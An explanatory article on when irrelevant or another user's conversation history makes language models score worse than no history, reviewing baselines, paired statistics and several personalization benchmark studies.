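# How irrelevant or mismatched conversation history can make a language model perform worse than no history

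## What does it mean for history to leave a model worse off than no history?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which are programs trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text they receive. Along with the user's newest message, the software usually gives the model some conversation history, meaning earlier messages from the present conversation or from past ones. Most of the time this helps. For example, someone who types "and in euros?" will get a useful reply only if the model also receives the previous question. But history can also make an answer worse than the one the model would have produced from the new message alone. The risk arises when the earlier messages come from another person, concern another subject, or have no bearing on the request. Whether the answer gets worse, and by how much, depends on the task, the model and what "no history"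 means.

### What the model receives at each turn

A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around the model keeps a transcript. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. Suppose a user and a chatbot have exchanged ten messages about a holiday, and the user writes an eleventh. The software sends the model one long input containing the developer's instructions on tone and rules, the ten earlier messages in order, each labelled as user or assistant, and the new request. The model processes all of it and produces a reply, which the software adds to the transcript for the next round.

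Both companies can also store the transcript for developers so that they don't have to resend it, but it remains part of the input. OpenAI still bills for every earlier token (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). Those tokens also count towards the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a single request and its reply can contain.

The history is only text in the input, so whoever assembles the input can change it. Anthropic notes that a developer may write the earlier assistant messages, so they need not have come from Claude. Experiments on history rely on being able to delete the earlier messages, replace them with someone else's, or invent new ones without changing the request.

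Older conversations can reach the prompt through stored memory, which consists of facts or summaries that the software saves from a user's past conversations and adds to later prompts. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The purpose is personalization, which means adapting the output to what is known about the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches it only when context seems likely to improve the response. Research systems usually select material by retrieval, a search of stored history for the items most similar to the request. Any such selection can go wrong and add a true fact about the user to a prompt where it is irrelevant. Users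 who want to avoid this can open a temporary chat in "Unpersonalized" mode, which starts without memories or custom instructions and so roughly matches a no-history condition.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, put the arrangement into symbols. A history of L turns is the list

h = {(u₁, r₁), …, (u_L, r_L)},

where each u is a user message and each r the reply to it. The next reply is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given the new message and the history:

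r_{L+1} = argmax_r P(r | u_{L+1}, h).

Dropping h from the formula gives the no-history case. They argue that if the earlier task is different enough from the new one, the reply should ideally not depend on h. In real models it does, and the history can make the reply better or worse.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A history is matched if it belongs to the user making the current request and mismatched if it belongs to someone else. It is irrelevant if it has no bearing on the request, whoever it belongs to. A mismatched history may still be quite relevant, such as a stranger's messages about the same software bug, while a user's own messages about gardening may be useless for a question about tax.

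History leaves a model worse off when the model scores lower with it than with no history. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with no history, 80 with a relevant history and 73 with an irrelevant one. The 10-point gain from relevant history shows that history can help on this task, and the 7-point drop from relevant to irrelevant history shows that it matters which history the model receives. But the model still scored 3 points higher with the irrelevant history than with none, perhaps because even unrelated messages showed it what form the answers should take. If it had scored 62 with the irrelevant history, the drop from relevant history would have been 18 points, but only the 8-point drop from the no-history score would be evidence of harm.

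Much of the literature on personalization compares one history with another. A common test, the wrong-user control, replaces a user's history with another user's and measures the change in score. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, point out that this swap measures sensitivity to a mismatched history, whereas removing the history measures whether the supplied one helps relative to none. A steep drop after a swap does not show whether the other user's history helps a little, has no effect or does harm. Finding out requires a no-history baseline, the score on the same task when the history is left out. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Conversational Benchmark*, made this comparison on Reddit threads, and some of their scores fell below the baseline.

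### Counting the loss question by question

The effect of history is the score with history minus the score without it, on the same items:

effect = (1/N) × Σ [score of item i with history − score of item i without history].

When the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the sum reduces to a count. Take an invented test of 100 questions on which an irrelevant history rescues 6 answers that would have been wrong and spoils 14 that would have been right. The effect is (6 − 14)/100, a net loss of 8 percentage points. The full set of outcomes might look like this:

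| | Right with history | Wrong with history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without history | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong without history | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Some studies, including one by Gupta and colleagues, express the change relative to the baseline instead. A fall from 70 to 62 would then be a change of about −11 percent, which a hasty reader could mistake for 11 points.

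A report that gave only the two averages, 70 and 62, would omit the inner cells of the table. The averages would be the same if history had rescued no answers and spoiled 8, or if it had rescued 20 and spoiled 28. Deleting the history would lose no good answers in the first case, but in the second it would lose 20 to save 28, so it would be worth trying to tell the two groups apart.

Gaps of this size between net and gross change do occur. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tracked individual answers before and after a program rewrote a model's instructions, and they call the total number of changed outcomes "churn". On 49 test questions about the hearsay rule in American law, one model's score fell by only one question, but 17 outcomes changed, 8 for the better and 9 for the worse. Their experiment changed the instructions and not the conversation history, but the same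 arithmetic applies to changes in history.

The paired counts also show how far chance could explain a loss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the questions whose outcome stayed the same and asks whether the changed ones lean in one direction more than coin tosses would. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sets out the exact version in an appendix. In the invented test 20 outcomes changed. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 14 would be

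p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,6)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. By the usual convention, which asks for a p below 0.05, this is weak evidence. With no rescues and 8 spoiled answers, the net loss is the same 8 points but p is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The size of the test matters as well: 60 rescues and 140 spoiled answers in 1,000 questions would again be a loss of 8 points, and chance would then be a hopeless explanation.

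Pairing also makes the estimate itself tighter. Some questions are easy and some are hard whatever the history, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other item by item removes that shared variation:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

In the invented test, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 6.7 points if we treat them as coming from separate sets of questions, and 4.4 points if we use the paired calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction in variance "free" and recommends the paired estimate wherever practical, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). The 2024 paper also gives a version for questions that come in related groups. Tests of history often have that structure, because one user may contribute several requests whose results are not independent.

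A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) changed the labels on the answer options of 50 reasoning questions. GPT-4o scored 39 both before and after, losing five correct answers and gaining five. But repeating the original prompt also changed four answers. Some of the 20 changes in the invented test might likewise have occurred without any history, so a careful experimenter runs the no-history prompt at least twice to see how much the answers vary on their own.

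### Three kinds of no-history baseline

The simplest baseline deletes the history from the prompt without changing the model. This suits ordinary chat models and tests whether the user would have done better to open a new chat. However, deleting the history can also remove cues about the expected length, tone and format of a reply. A baseline that researchers describe as free of conversation may also still contain some of it. The one that Li and colleagues use includes the post that opened the thread.

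Other systems supply the history in a form other than text. Romanova and colleagues, for instance, trained an additional component that compresses a user's past items into eight vectors (lists of numbers) and feeds them to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Researchers can hide the history from such a system at test time and keep everything else the same, so a single trained system produces both scores. But that system was trained only on inputs that included a history. Part of any drop in score when the history is hidden may come from this mismatch with training, in which case the baseline is too low and the history looks more useful, or less harmful, than it is.

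A separate model trained without history avoids this problem because it has learned to use the request alone. It is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether to build the history component. But results vary between training runs. When Romanova and colleagues repeated one run with the same random seed, accuracy fell from 74.5 to 73.5 percent, so a one-point difference between separately trained models may mean very little.

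The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. For example, if a system scored 62 with a stranger's history and 60 with the history hidden, while a model trained without history scored 65, the stranger's history would help by 2 points against the first baseline and hurt by 3 against the second. Romanova and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with histories from similar users. A claim that history left a model worse off than no history is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

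### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can make a model look better than it is when one class is much more common than the other. If six items in seven belong to one class, a model that always names that class scores 86 percent. The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this by using all four combinations of predicted and actual class. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is the level of guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

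For numerical predictions, mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have a mean absolute error of 3 and a root mean squared error of about 4.6. Lower is better for both measures, so history has made the model worse if the score with history minus the score without it is positive.

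An error score can also rise because replies are in the wrong format, even when the model's judgement is little changed. When Romanova and colleagues supplied users' own histories as plain text in a product-rating task, mean absolute error rose from 0.745 to 1.032. Most of the increase came from format failures. The share of replies with a usable number fell from 97 to 90 percent, while the error among usable ratings changed little.

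For written replies, ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference text, either in single words (ROUGE-1) or in the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order (ROUGE-L). SBERT similarity represents each text's meaning as a vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

ROUGE and SBERT scores both compare the model's reply with a reference, which in the Reddit benchmark of Li and colleagues is the one reply the user posted. A model therefore loses points for writing something more accurate, kinder or just different, and gains them for reproducing the user's mistake. SBERT compares meaning, so it penalizes paraphrase less than ROUGE, which compares word overlap. But it doesn't measure truth, and two sentences that differ only by a "not" can score as very similar. A lower ROUGE or SBERT score after a change of history is good evidence that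 the model has become worse at predicting what this person would write. To find out whether the reply has become less useful to the person reading it, someone would have to judge the replies themselves.

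## What happens when a model is shown a stranger's conversation?

The most direct test of this question is in Li and colleagues' Reddit benchmark. In one condition, they gave the models a conversation drawn at random from the dataset and compared the scores with those from a baseline with no conversation. The random conversation made all four models worse at writing a user's next reply, but better, often by a wide margin, at predicting whether readers would vote a reply up or down. Li and colleagues focus on the losses and warn that irrelevant history can do harm, but the gains are just as consistent in their data, so an explanation has to cover both.

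### Three prediction tasks from Reddit threads

On Reddit, a user starts a thread with a post, other people comment on it, and readers vote each comment up or down. A comment's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Li and colleagues built PersonaConvBench from Reddit threads in ten domains: art, books, entrepreneurship, gaming, life, movies, politics, science, technology and world news. They kept a thread only if more than four people took part and its author replied at least four times, in at least two branches of the discussion. They included only users with three such threads. They presented PersonaConvBench in December 2025 at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

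Every test item concerns one reply by a thread's author. In what Li and colleagues call sentiment classification, the model reads the reply and predicts whether its score is positive or negative. The label is based on votes, not tone, so a cheerful reply that readers voted down counts as negative. In impact forecasting, the model predicts the score itself. In next-text generation, the model has to write the reply without seeing it.

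In the study's writing task, a model's reply can score well if it matches the gist of the user's real reply but not its manner. In one example, a user had asked about paying off credit cards, and a commenter advised against closing the accounts afterwards because that could lower the user's credit score. The model wrote a grateful reply promising to keep the cards open and try not to use them. The real reply was a short correction saying that the user had only meant to stop using most of the cards, not to close them. The model's reply received an SBERT similarity of 0.72 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.36, both well above the averages for any model in the study.

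For the two voting tasks, Li and colleagues chose the author's reply with the score furthest from zero, provided it was at least three points away. Positive replies outnumbered negative ones by about eleven to one in the raw data, so they discarded the lower-scoring 55 percent of the positive cases. About 6,000 threads remained, with five or six positive replies for every negative one (the paper gives both ratios). A program that always answered "positive" would therefore be right 83 to 86 percent of the time.

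### What the model saw in each condition

In the full condition, the prompt contained the earlier messages in the current thread, other material from the same user, and a worked example (a solved case that shows the model what to do) from that user. This is matched history, and most of it is relevant.

For the random-thread condition, Li and colleagues built the worked example from all the messages in a randomly chosen thread, whether or not the user had taken part in it. Such a thread is nearly always both mismatched and irrelevant. Because the author and the subject change together, their effects are confounded, and Romanova and colleagues try to separate them.

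The baseline left out the conversation but kept the user's opening post, which gave the model the thread's topic and a sample of the user's writing. It also included a worked example, the same for every test item, only to show the format of the question and answer.

### Worse at writing, better at predicting votes

Higher scores are better on every measure of the writing task. METEOR counts words in the reply that match the reference, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, while BLEU counts short sequences of words that the two share.

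| Model | Input | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BLEU | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Baseline | 0.2248 | 0.1565 | 0.2316 | 0.0206 | 0.4322 |
| | Random thread | 0.2137 | 0.1508 | 0.2139 | 0.0188 | 0.4122 |
| | Own history | 0.2777 | 0.2115 | 0.2677 | 0.0604 | 0.4757 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Baseline | 0.1645 | 0.1130 | 0.1636 | 0.0123 | 0.3512 |
| | Random thread | 0.1224 | 0.0812 | 0.1447 | 0.0063 | 0.2676 |
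| | Own history | 0.2161 | 0.1719 | 0.1913 | 0.0509 | 0.3942 |
| Llama 3.3 | Baseline | 0.1540 | 0.1009 | 0.1659 | 0.0089 | 0.3339 |
| | Random thread | 0.1431 | 0.0955 | 0.1520 | 0.0082 | 0.3055 |
| | Own history | 0.2055 | 0.1572 | 0.1838 | 0.0480 | 0.3733 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Baseline | 0.1359 | 0.0911 | 0.1401 | 0.0083 | 0.3307 |
| | Random thread | 0.1152 | 0.0815 | 0.1135 | 0.0077 | 0.2754 |
| | Own history | 0.1786 | 0.1395 | 0.1649 | 0.0423 | 0.3699 |

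All four models scored below the baseline on all five measures when given the random thread. SBERT similarity fell by 24 percent for Claude, 17 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 9 percent for Llama and 5 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude's drop was about twice as large as its gain from the user's own history.

The voting tasks gave different results. In the next table, F1 combines the share of "positive" predictions that were right with the share of positive replies that the model found. For the two error measures, lower is better.

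| Model | Input | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Baseline | 0.7862 | 0.8720 | 0.2266 | 350.29 | 113.46 |
| | Random thread | 0.8868 | 0.9336 | 0.5726 | 316.84 | 97.83 |
| | Own history | 0.9122 | 0.9481 | 0.6770 | 310.09 | 97.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Baseline | 0.8192 | 0.8908 | 0.3666 | 344.75 | 109.27 |
| | Random thread | 0.8956 | 0.9384 | 0.6113 | 351.17 | 99.25 |
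| | Own history | 0.9109 | 0.9474 | 0.6721 | 282.48 | 85.39 |
| Llama 3.3 | Baseline | 0.7305 | 0.7495 | 0.2333 | 350.43 | 113.18 |
| | Random thread | 0.8215 | 0.8099 | 0.3273 | 330.83 | 109.05 |
| | Own history | 0.8458 | 0.8401 | 0.4420 | 319.83 | 101.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Baseline | 0.7092 | 0.7362 | 0.2586 | 353.80 | 112.52 |
| | Random thread | 0.8584 | 0.8548 | 0.4967 | 551.67 | 111.09 |
| | Own history | 0.8853 | 0.8848 | 0.6070 | 300.03 | 89.59 |

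In classification, every model scored above the baseline on every measure when given the random thread. Accuracy rose by 8 points for Claude, 9 for Llama, 10 for GPT-4.1 and 15 for DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the random thread with the user's own history added only two or three points more, so about four fifths of the accuracy that history seemed to add did not require the user's own history. The 198 percent classification gain in Li and colleagues' abstract is the rise in GPT-4.1's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from 0.2266 to 0.6770. A random thread raised it to 0.5726, a gain of 153 percent.

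The predictions of exact scores were mixed. Mean absolute error fell for all four models when they received the random thread. Root mean squared error fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama, rose slightly for Claude, and jumped from 353.80 to 551.67 for DeepSeek-R1. A few enormous errors would be enough to produce this split. With 6,000 test items, a single prediction that missed by about 33,000 points would account for DeepSeek-R1's entire jump:

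√[(551.67² − 353.80²) × 6,000] ≈ 33,000.

The jump is poor evidence that strangers' threads generally worsened DeepSeek-R1's forecasts, because its error on the typical item hardly changed. A few extreme answers would still matter to anyone who relied on them, but it is unclear whether they were real forecasts or numbers that a program extracted from a rambling reply.

A user's own history did not always help either, although Li and colleagues write that it improved performance for every task and model. GPT-4o-mini, for which they give no random-thread results, scored 0.2120 on METEOR with the user's history and 0.2198 without it. Its classification accuracy on threads about books was also lower with the history, at 68.4 percent compared with 69.4 percent without it.

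### Does noise explain the losses?

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to noise, suggesting that unrelated conversation can lead the model to misinterpret what the user means or where the discussion stands. This is plausible for the writing task. A model given forty comments about a video game might carry their vocabulary or joking tone into a reply about credit cards, which would lower its scores on both the overlap measures and SBERT.

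But the researchers measured only the scores. They did not check whether the models' replies contained material from the random thread, or whether scores fell further when the thread was longer or stranger. They also did not compare a real stranger's conversation with neutral filler of the same length. The experiment therefore shows that scores fell when models were given a random thread, but evidence on the causes has to come from other experiments.

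The paper's own classification results also count against the simplest version of the explanation, that an unrelated thread mainly confused the models about the user. That confusion should have made the voting task harder too, since predicting how readers will receive a reply depends on understanding the reply, but accuracy went up. Noise could still be part of the explanation if the thread also supplied something useful that outweighed the noise only when the model had to choose between two labels.

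### What a random thread might still teach

A Reddit thread from this dataset contains dozens of comments with their scores, and some of that information applies to any user. The following is inference, because Li and colleagues did not vary these features separately.

A random thread could show the model what scores usually look like. The baselines were so weak in this respect that all four were less accurate than a program that always answers "positive". After reading a thread in which nearly every comment has a positive score, a model may give that answer more often. In score prediction, the model could also use the thread to estimate whether typical scores are closer to 5 or to 5,000.

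That cannot be all of it, however. A model that merely said "positive" more often would recognize fewer of the negative replies, and the published figures imply the opposite. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, accuracy and F1 together determine how many answers of each kind were right:

correct positives = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / [2 × (1 − F1)].

In every 1,000 replies, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 728 as positive and 58 as negative under the baseline, against 796 and 91 with the random thread. Claude went from 737 and 82 to 795 and 100. Both models became better at telling the two groups apart, which fits the rise in MCC. (The same formula gives impossible results for Llama and DeepSeek-R1, with more correct negatives than there were negative replies. Li and colleagues evidently used another version of F1 for those two, so the column should not be compared across models.)

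The random thread may have made the question clearer. "Positive" sounds like a description of tone, so a model could easily label a polite but unpopular reply as positive. A page of comments with their votes shows that the label refers to popularity, and also shows what these users tend to reward. The baseline's single fixed example would convey much less of this. Another possible explanation is that the random-thread prompts contained more of the current discussion than the baseline prompts did.

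The model can learn fewer such general lessons from a stranger's conversation when its task is to write the next reply. It has to produce what a particular person would say about a particular subject, but the conversation shows someone else discussing something else. If the model treats that conversation as an example to follow, its reply will shift towards the length and style of the stranger's messages.

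### Weak points in the comparison

Li and colleagues do not make clear how much of the current thread they kept in each condition. They describe the random thread as context unrelated to the test item. For both baselines, they say they removed the complete context and kept a limited part of the dialogue, enough to make the task solvable, but they do not specify which part.

The meaning of the writing losses depends on whether the random-thread prompt kept the user's opening post. If it did, the model had everything relevant that the baseline had, plus a stranger's conversation, and the lower score is a sign that the added conversation did harm. If it didn't, the model also lost its best clue to the subject and the user's style, so some of the drop reflects missing information. The large classification gains suggest that the prompt kept a fair amount of the current thread, but this is a guess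 from the results.

Even on the favourable reading, the stranger's conversation replaced the worked example, so the models lost a clean, fixed demonstration and gained unrelated text at the same time. A better experiment would keep the fixed example in every prompt and add the stranger's conversation separately.

The scoring of the written replies raises a further difficulty. GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 each produced ten candidate replies, and Li and colleagues scored the one with the highest SBERT similarity to the user's real reply. A chatbot in use has no access to the real reply and could not choose this way. Claude produced only one candidate per item because of restrictions on its output. If the similarity of a model's replies follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of ten will on average score about

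μ + 1.54σ.

The measured effect of a random thread on those three models is therefore the change in the mean plus 1.54 times the change in the spread, σ. If a thread lowers the average score by 0.03 but raises σ by 0.01, the measured loss is only about 0.015, so best-of-ten scoring hides about half the damage. It can also exaggerate the damage if the replies become more alike. Claude's loss was the largest of the four, but it wasn't measured with best-of-ten scoring, so the results don't establish that Claude was more easily misled than GPT-4.1. The number of attempts can't explain all the differences, though, because DeepSeek-R1 lost 17 percent even with ten attempts.

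The description of the sampling is also inconsistent. The main text specifies greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so ten attempts would normally produce ten identical replies. The appendix gives a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens partly random. Selecting the best of ten replies makes sense only with the appendix setting. The paper shows other signs of hasty assembly. The caption to the Llama and DeepSeek-R1 results describes their random-thread scores as missing, although the table includes them, and the prompt template for the writing task ends with a request for the sign of a score.

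Li and colleagues tested significance only for the user's own history against the baseline, and only in the writing task, but their results allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the random thread's effect. A t-statistic is an average difference divided by its standard error, so GPT-4.1's SBERT difference of 0.0435 with the user's own history and t of 21.9 imply a standard error of about 0.002. If the random-thread comparison was about as variable, GPT-4.1's loss of 0.0200 is ten standard errors from zero and the other three models' losses are even further from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these losses.

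On BLEU, the losses of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 are between 0.0006 and 0.0018, each less than one standard error by the same estimate. All four models score worse on all five measures, but these three of the twenty results could easily have gone the other way. The five measures also grade the same replies, so their results are far from independent.

### A stranger's history and newer models

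AI companies have since replaced all four models, and no one appears to have repeated the Reddit experiment on their successors. The closest study is about shopping. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a video platform with a built-in shop. Each case consists of a vague search, the products the user viewed afterwards (about 14 on average), and the one the user bought. The model has to pick out the purchase. The history is a list of products and videos from up to 60 days before the search.

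Yang and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorized which products go with which searches. They ran 500 cases with no history, with the user's own history, and with another user's history of equal length, keeping everything else the same. The score is the percentage of head-to-head comparisons in which the model chose the product the user bought over one the user viewed but didn't buy, so guessing would score 50. The table shows the score without history and the change in points with each kind of history.

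| Model | Score with no history | Change with another user's history | Change with own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3 | −0.6 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | −2.7 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | −0.6 | +10.4 |

This design is much cleaner than the Reddit one because the request and the options stayed the same and the baseline contains no history. The stranger's history lowered the scores of all three models, but only by 0.6 points for two of them and 2.7 for GPT-5.2. Yang and colleagues describe the results as close to those without history and give no error bars. With 500 cases, a gap of 0.6 points is negligible. The 2.7-point drop might be real. GPT-5.2 gained the most from the right history and lost the most from the wrong one, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

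In another test on 500 cases, Yang and colleagues shuffled the histories and counted how often a model ranked the purchased product first. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 21.9 percent of cases with a shuffled history and 24.2 percent with the true one. Qwen3-235B did so in 20.5 and 22.7 percent. In their main experiment, the same two models scored 22.2 and 21.2 percent with no history. Shuffled histories again produced slightly lower scores than no history, but the differences are too small to be meaningful when comparing two separate experiments.

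Choosing a product is more like the voting task than the writing task, yet a stranger's history produced none of the gains that a random thread produced on Reddit. This may be because Yang and colleagues gave the models long step-by-step instructions and an exact output format in every condition, which left little for the models to learn about the task from another person's shopping records. If so, the Reddit gains came largely from a baseline that explained the task poorly, and would shrink with better instructions. The shopping test is less informative about the Reddit losses, because its histories contain no conversation for a model to imitate and the answer is a choice from a list.

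## Is the harm done by the wrong person or by the wrong topic?

Replacing a user's history with another user's changes whose history it is and usually what it is about. Suppose a model has to sort a story about a budget debate into a news section, and an experimenter swaps the political reporter's past articles for a food writer's. If the model does worse, you can't tell from the swap alone whether the change of writer or the change of subject caused it. Romanova and colleagues designed a series of replacement histories to separate the two effects. On their main task, the change of subject caused most of the damage, and the model did almost as well with strangers' articles on the right subjects as with the user's own. On several other tasks, a stranger's history made hardly any difference.

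### Six articles by somebody else

The main task comes from LaMP, a public collection of personalization tests. The model reads a news article and assigns it to one of 15 categories, such as politics, travel or sports. The "user" is the article's author, and the history is six other articles by that author, without their categories. The test set has 1,605 articles by 323 authors. Always choosing the most common category would give 47.6 percent accuracy.

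Romanova and colleagues kept the language model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed and trained the components that compress the history. They ran the training three times from different random starting points, always with users' own histories. At test time, they changed only the history.

For the standard wrong-user control, they gave each author the history of another author picked at random. They then made the replacements progressively more similar to the original, measuring similarity by the cosine between the histories' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In the similar-user condition, they paired authors so that the total similarity across all pairs was as high as possible. They also built artificial histories from six articles by other people, chosen so that their average vector was close to the target author's. In the strictest version, each replacement article also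 had the same category as the article it replaced.

The last two columns of the table show the difference in percentage points from each no-history baseline.

| History | Similarity to own history | Accuracy | Compared with model trained without history | Compared with hidden history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | 1 | 0.7936 | +2.3 | +4.8 |
| Assembled, matched on text and category | 0.941 | 0.7844 | +1.3 | +3.9 |
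| Assembled, matched on text | 0.948 | 0.7819 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Assembled, matched less closely | 0.90 | 0.7583 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Similar user's | 0.900 | 0.7578 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| Random user's | 0.834 | 0.6924 | −7.9 | −5.3 |
| Hidden at test time | – | 0.7454 | −2.6 | 0 |
| None, separate model trained without history | – | 0.7709 | 0 | +2.6 |

### How much of the drop is harm?

The model scored 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's, but more than three quarters of that gap is damage from the stranger's articles. Compared with a model that had learned to work without a history, the user's own history added only 2.3 points, while the random user's history lowered the score by 7.9 (figures are rounded). When the baseline is hidden history instead, the 10.1 points split almost evenly into a gain of 4.8 and a loss of 5.3.

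So a random user's history did harm by either standard. Across the three training runs, the loss ranged from 6.7 to 8.7 points against the model trained without history and from 4.4 to 6.2 points against hidden history. Badly formatted replies don't explain the loss, because more than 99 percent of replies in every condition were exact category names.

The two baselines differ by 2.6 points, a rough measure of the effect of the mismatch with training in the hidden-history condition. This gap is large enough that whether a similar user's history helps or hurts depends on the baseline. An engineer running the existing system, unsure whose history is attached to a request, would gain 5.3 points by hiding a random user's history but lose 1.2 by hiding a similar user's. Compared with the model that never had a history, however, the similar user's history scored 1.3 points lower. Both similar-user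 differences kept their sign in all three runs, but each shrank to less than half a point in one run, so they are much less certain than the losses from random histories.

### Category names are enough to do the damage

To test the role of topic more directly, Romanova and colleagues replaced each of the six articles with its category name. A list such as "politics, politics, crime" shows what someone writes about but not how they write. The system scored 0.7666 with the author's own category names and 0.6795 with a random author's. That 8.7-point gap is 86 percent of the gap between the full histories.

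Category names alone reproduced the harm from a stranger's history but not the benefit of the author's own. A stranger's category names lowered accuracy slightly more than the stranger's full articles did, while the author's own category names left the system 0.4 points below the model trained without history. The system had learned from full articles and had never seen a bare list of categories, so it may have handled the lists differently.

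The results for individual articles fit the same explanation, since the author's own history helped only when it covered the right topic. Showing that history instead of hiding it added 9.7 points in the 850 cases where the right category appeared among the author's six past articles, and subtracted 0.7 points in the other 755.

Romanova and colleagues also compared the author's own history with a similar author's, according to which of the two contained the right category:

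| Right category appears in | Test articles | Lead of own history over similar user's |
|---|---|---|
| Own history only | 236 | +9.6 points |
| Both histories | 614 | +3.0 points |
| Similar user's history only | 183 | −4.6 points |

In the last row, a different person's writing on the same topic was more useful than the same person's writing on a different topic. The difference is about eight articles, which is little evidence by itself, but it is in the direction we would expect if the wrong topic causes the harm.

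However, topic does not explain the whole difference. The overall lead of 3.6 points and the three rows above imply that the author's own history was also ahead by about 4 points on the remaining 572 articles, where neither history contained the right category. In those cases the system must have used something else in the author's articles. It was also doing more than copying the most frequent category in the history, since a vote among the six past categories would be right only 43.6 percent of the time.

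### How close does a stranger's history have to be?

When the assembled histories matched the author's own in text similarity, the author's own history led by only 1.2 points. Matching the categories as well reduced the lead to 0.9 points. The 95 percent interval for that smaller lead is 0.1 to 1.8 points when both training runs and users are resampled, but −0.3 to 2.1 when it is based only on the variation among the three runs, so the lead may be zero.

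These assembled histories drew on almost six authors each, on average, so none reflected a single person's habits or views. This doesn't seem to have lowered the score. At a similarity of 0.90, an assembled history scored 0.7583 and a real similar author's history scored 0.7578.

Choosing articles with similar text removes 9.2 of the 10.1 points of the penalty, but the experiment does not establish how much of that is due to topic. Text similarity also picks up style, vocabulary and perhaps outlook, so the chosen articles may come from authors who resemble the user in other ways.

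The penalty also depended on how much of the history was wrong. Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles one at a time and measured the change from the author's complete history:

| Articles replaced | With a random user's | With a similar user's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| 5 | −6.9 | −2.5 |
| 6 | −10.1 | −3.6 |

When one or two of the six articles in the history came from a random author, performance barely changed. With four, the system did worse than the model trained without history, and with five, it did worse than it had with its own history hidden. For this system, attaching the wrong account would therefore be a serious problem, while an occasional misplaced item in a user's record would be minor.

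Swapping in a random user's history did less harm when it was more similar to the original user's history. Each additional 0.01 of cosine similarity was associated with a penalty about 1.2 points smaller. Pairs chosen for their similarity showed no clear trend, so the trend among random pairs can't be extrapolated to predict the effect of a perfect match.

### New users suffer the harm without the benefit

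The training data included earlier articles by all 323 test authors, so the system could have learned to recognize an author from the history and recall what that author tends to write about. This would help explain why an author's own history gave better results than another author's on articles whose category appeared in neither history.

To check, Romanova and colleagues divided the authors into two groups, trained on one group at a time, and tested on both. The table shows how much better the user's own history performed than each alternative, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals.

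| Alternative | Users seen in training | Users not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Assembled, matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Assembled, matched on text and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

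For new users, their own history scores 0.65 points higher than a similar user's. The interval includes zero but extends up to 2.2 points, so using the right person's history could still help slightly.

The difference between the first two rows shows that a random user's history fell below hidden history by 7.3 points for familiar users and 7.1 for new ones. The benefit of the right history mostly disappeared for new users, but the damage from a random one hardly changed. A wrong-user control on new users would therefore show a seemingly healthy gain of 7.9 points, of which 7.1 would be harm from the random history. Romanova and colleagues did not train a separate no-history model for these groups, so the results can't be compared with one. They also trained on only half as many authors, which may have limited what the system learned about using histories in general.

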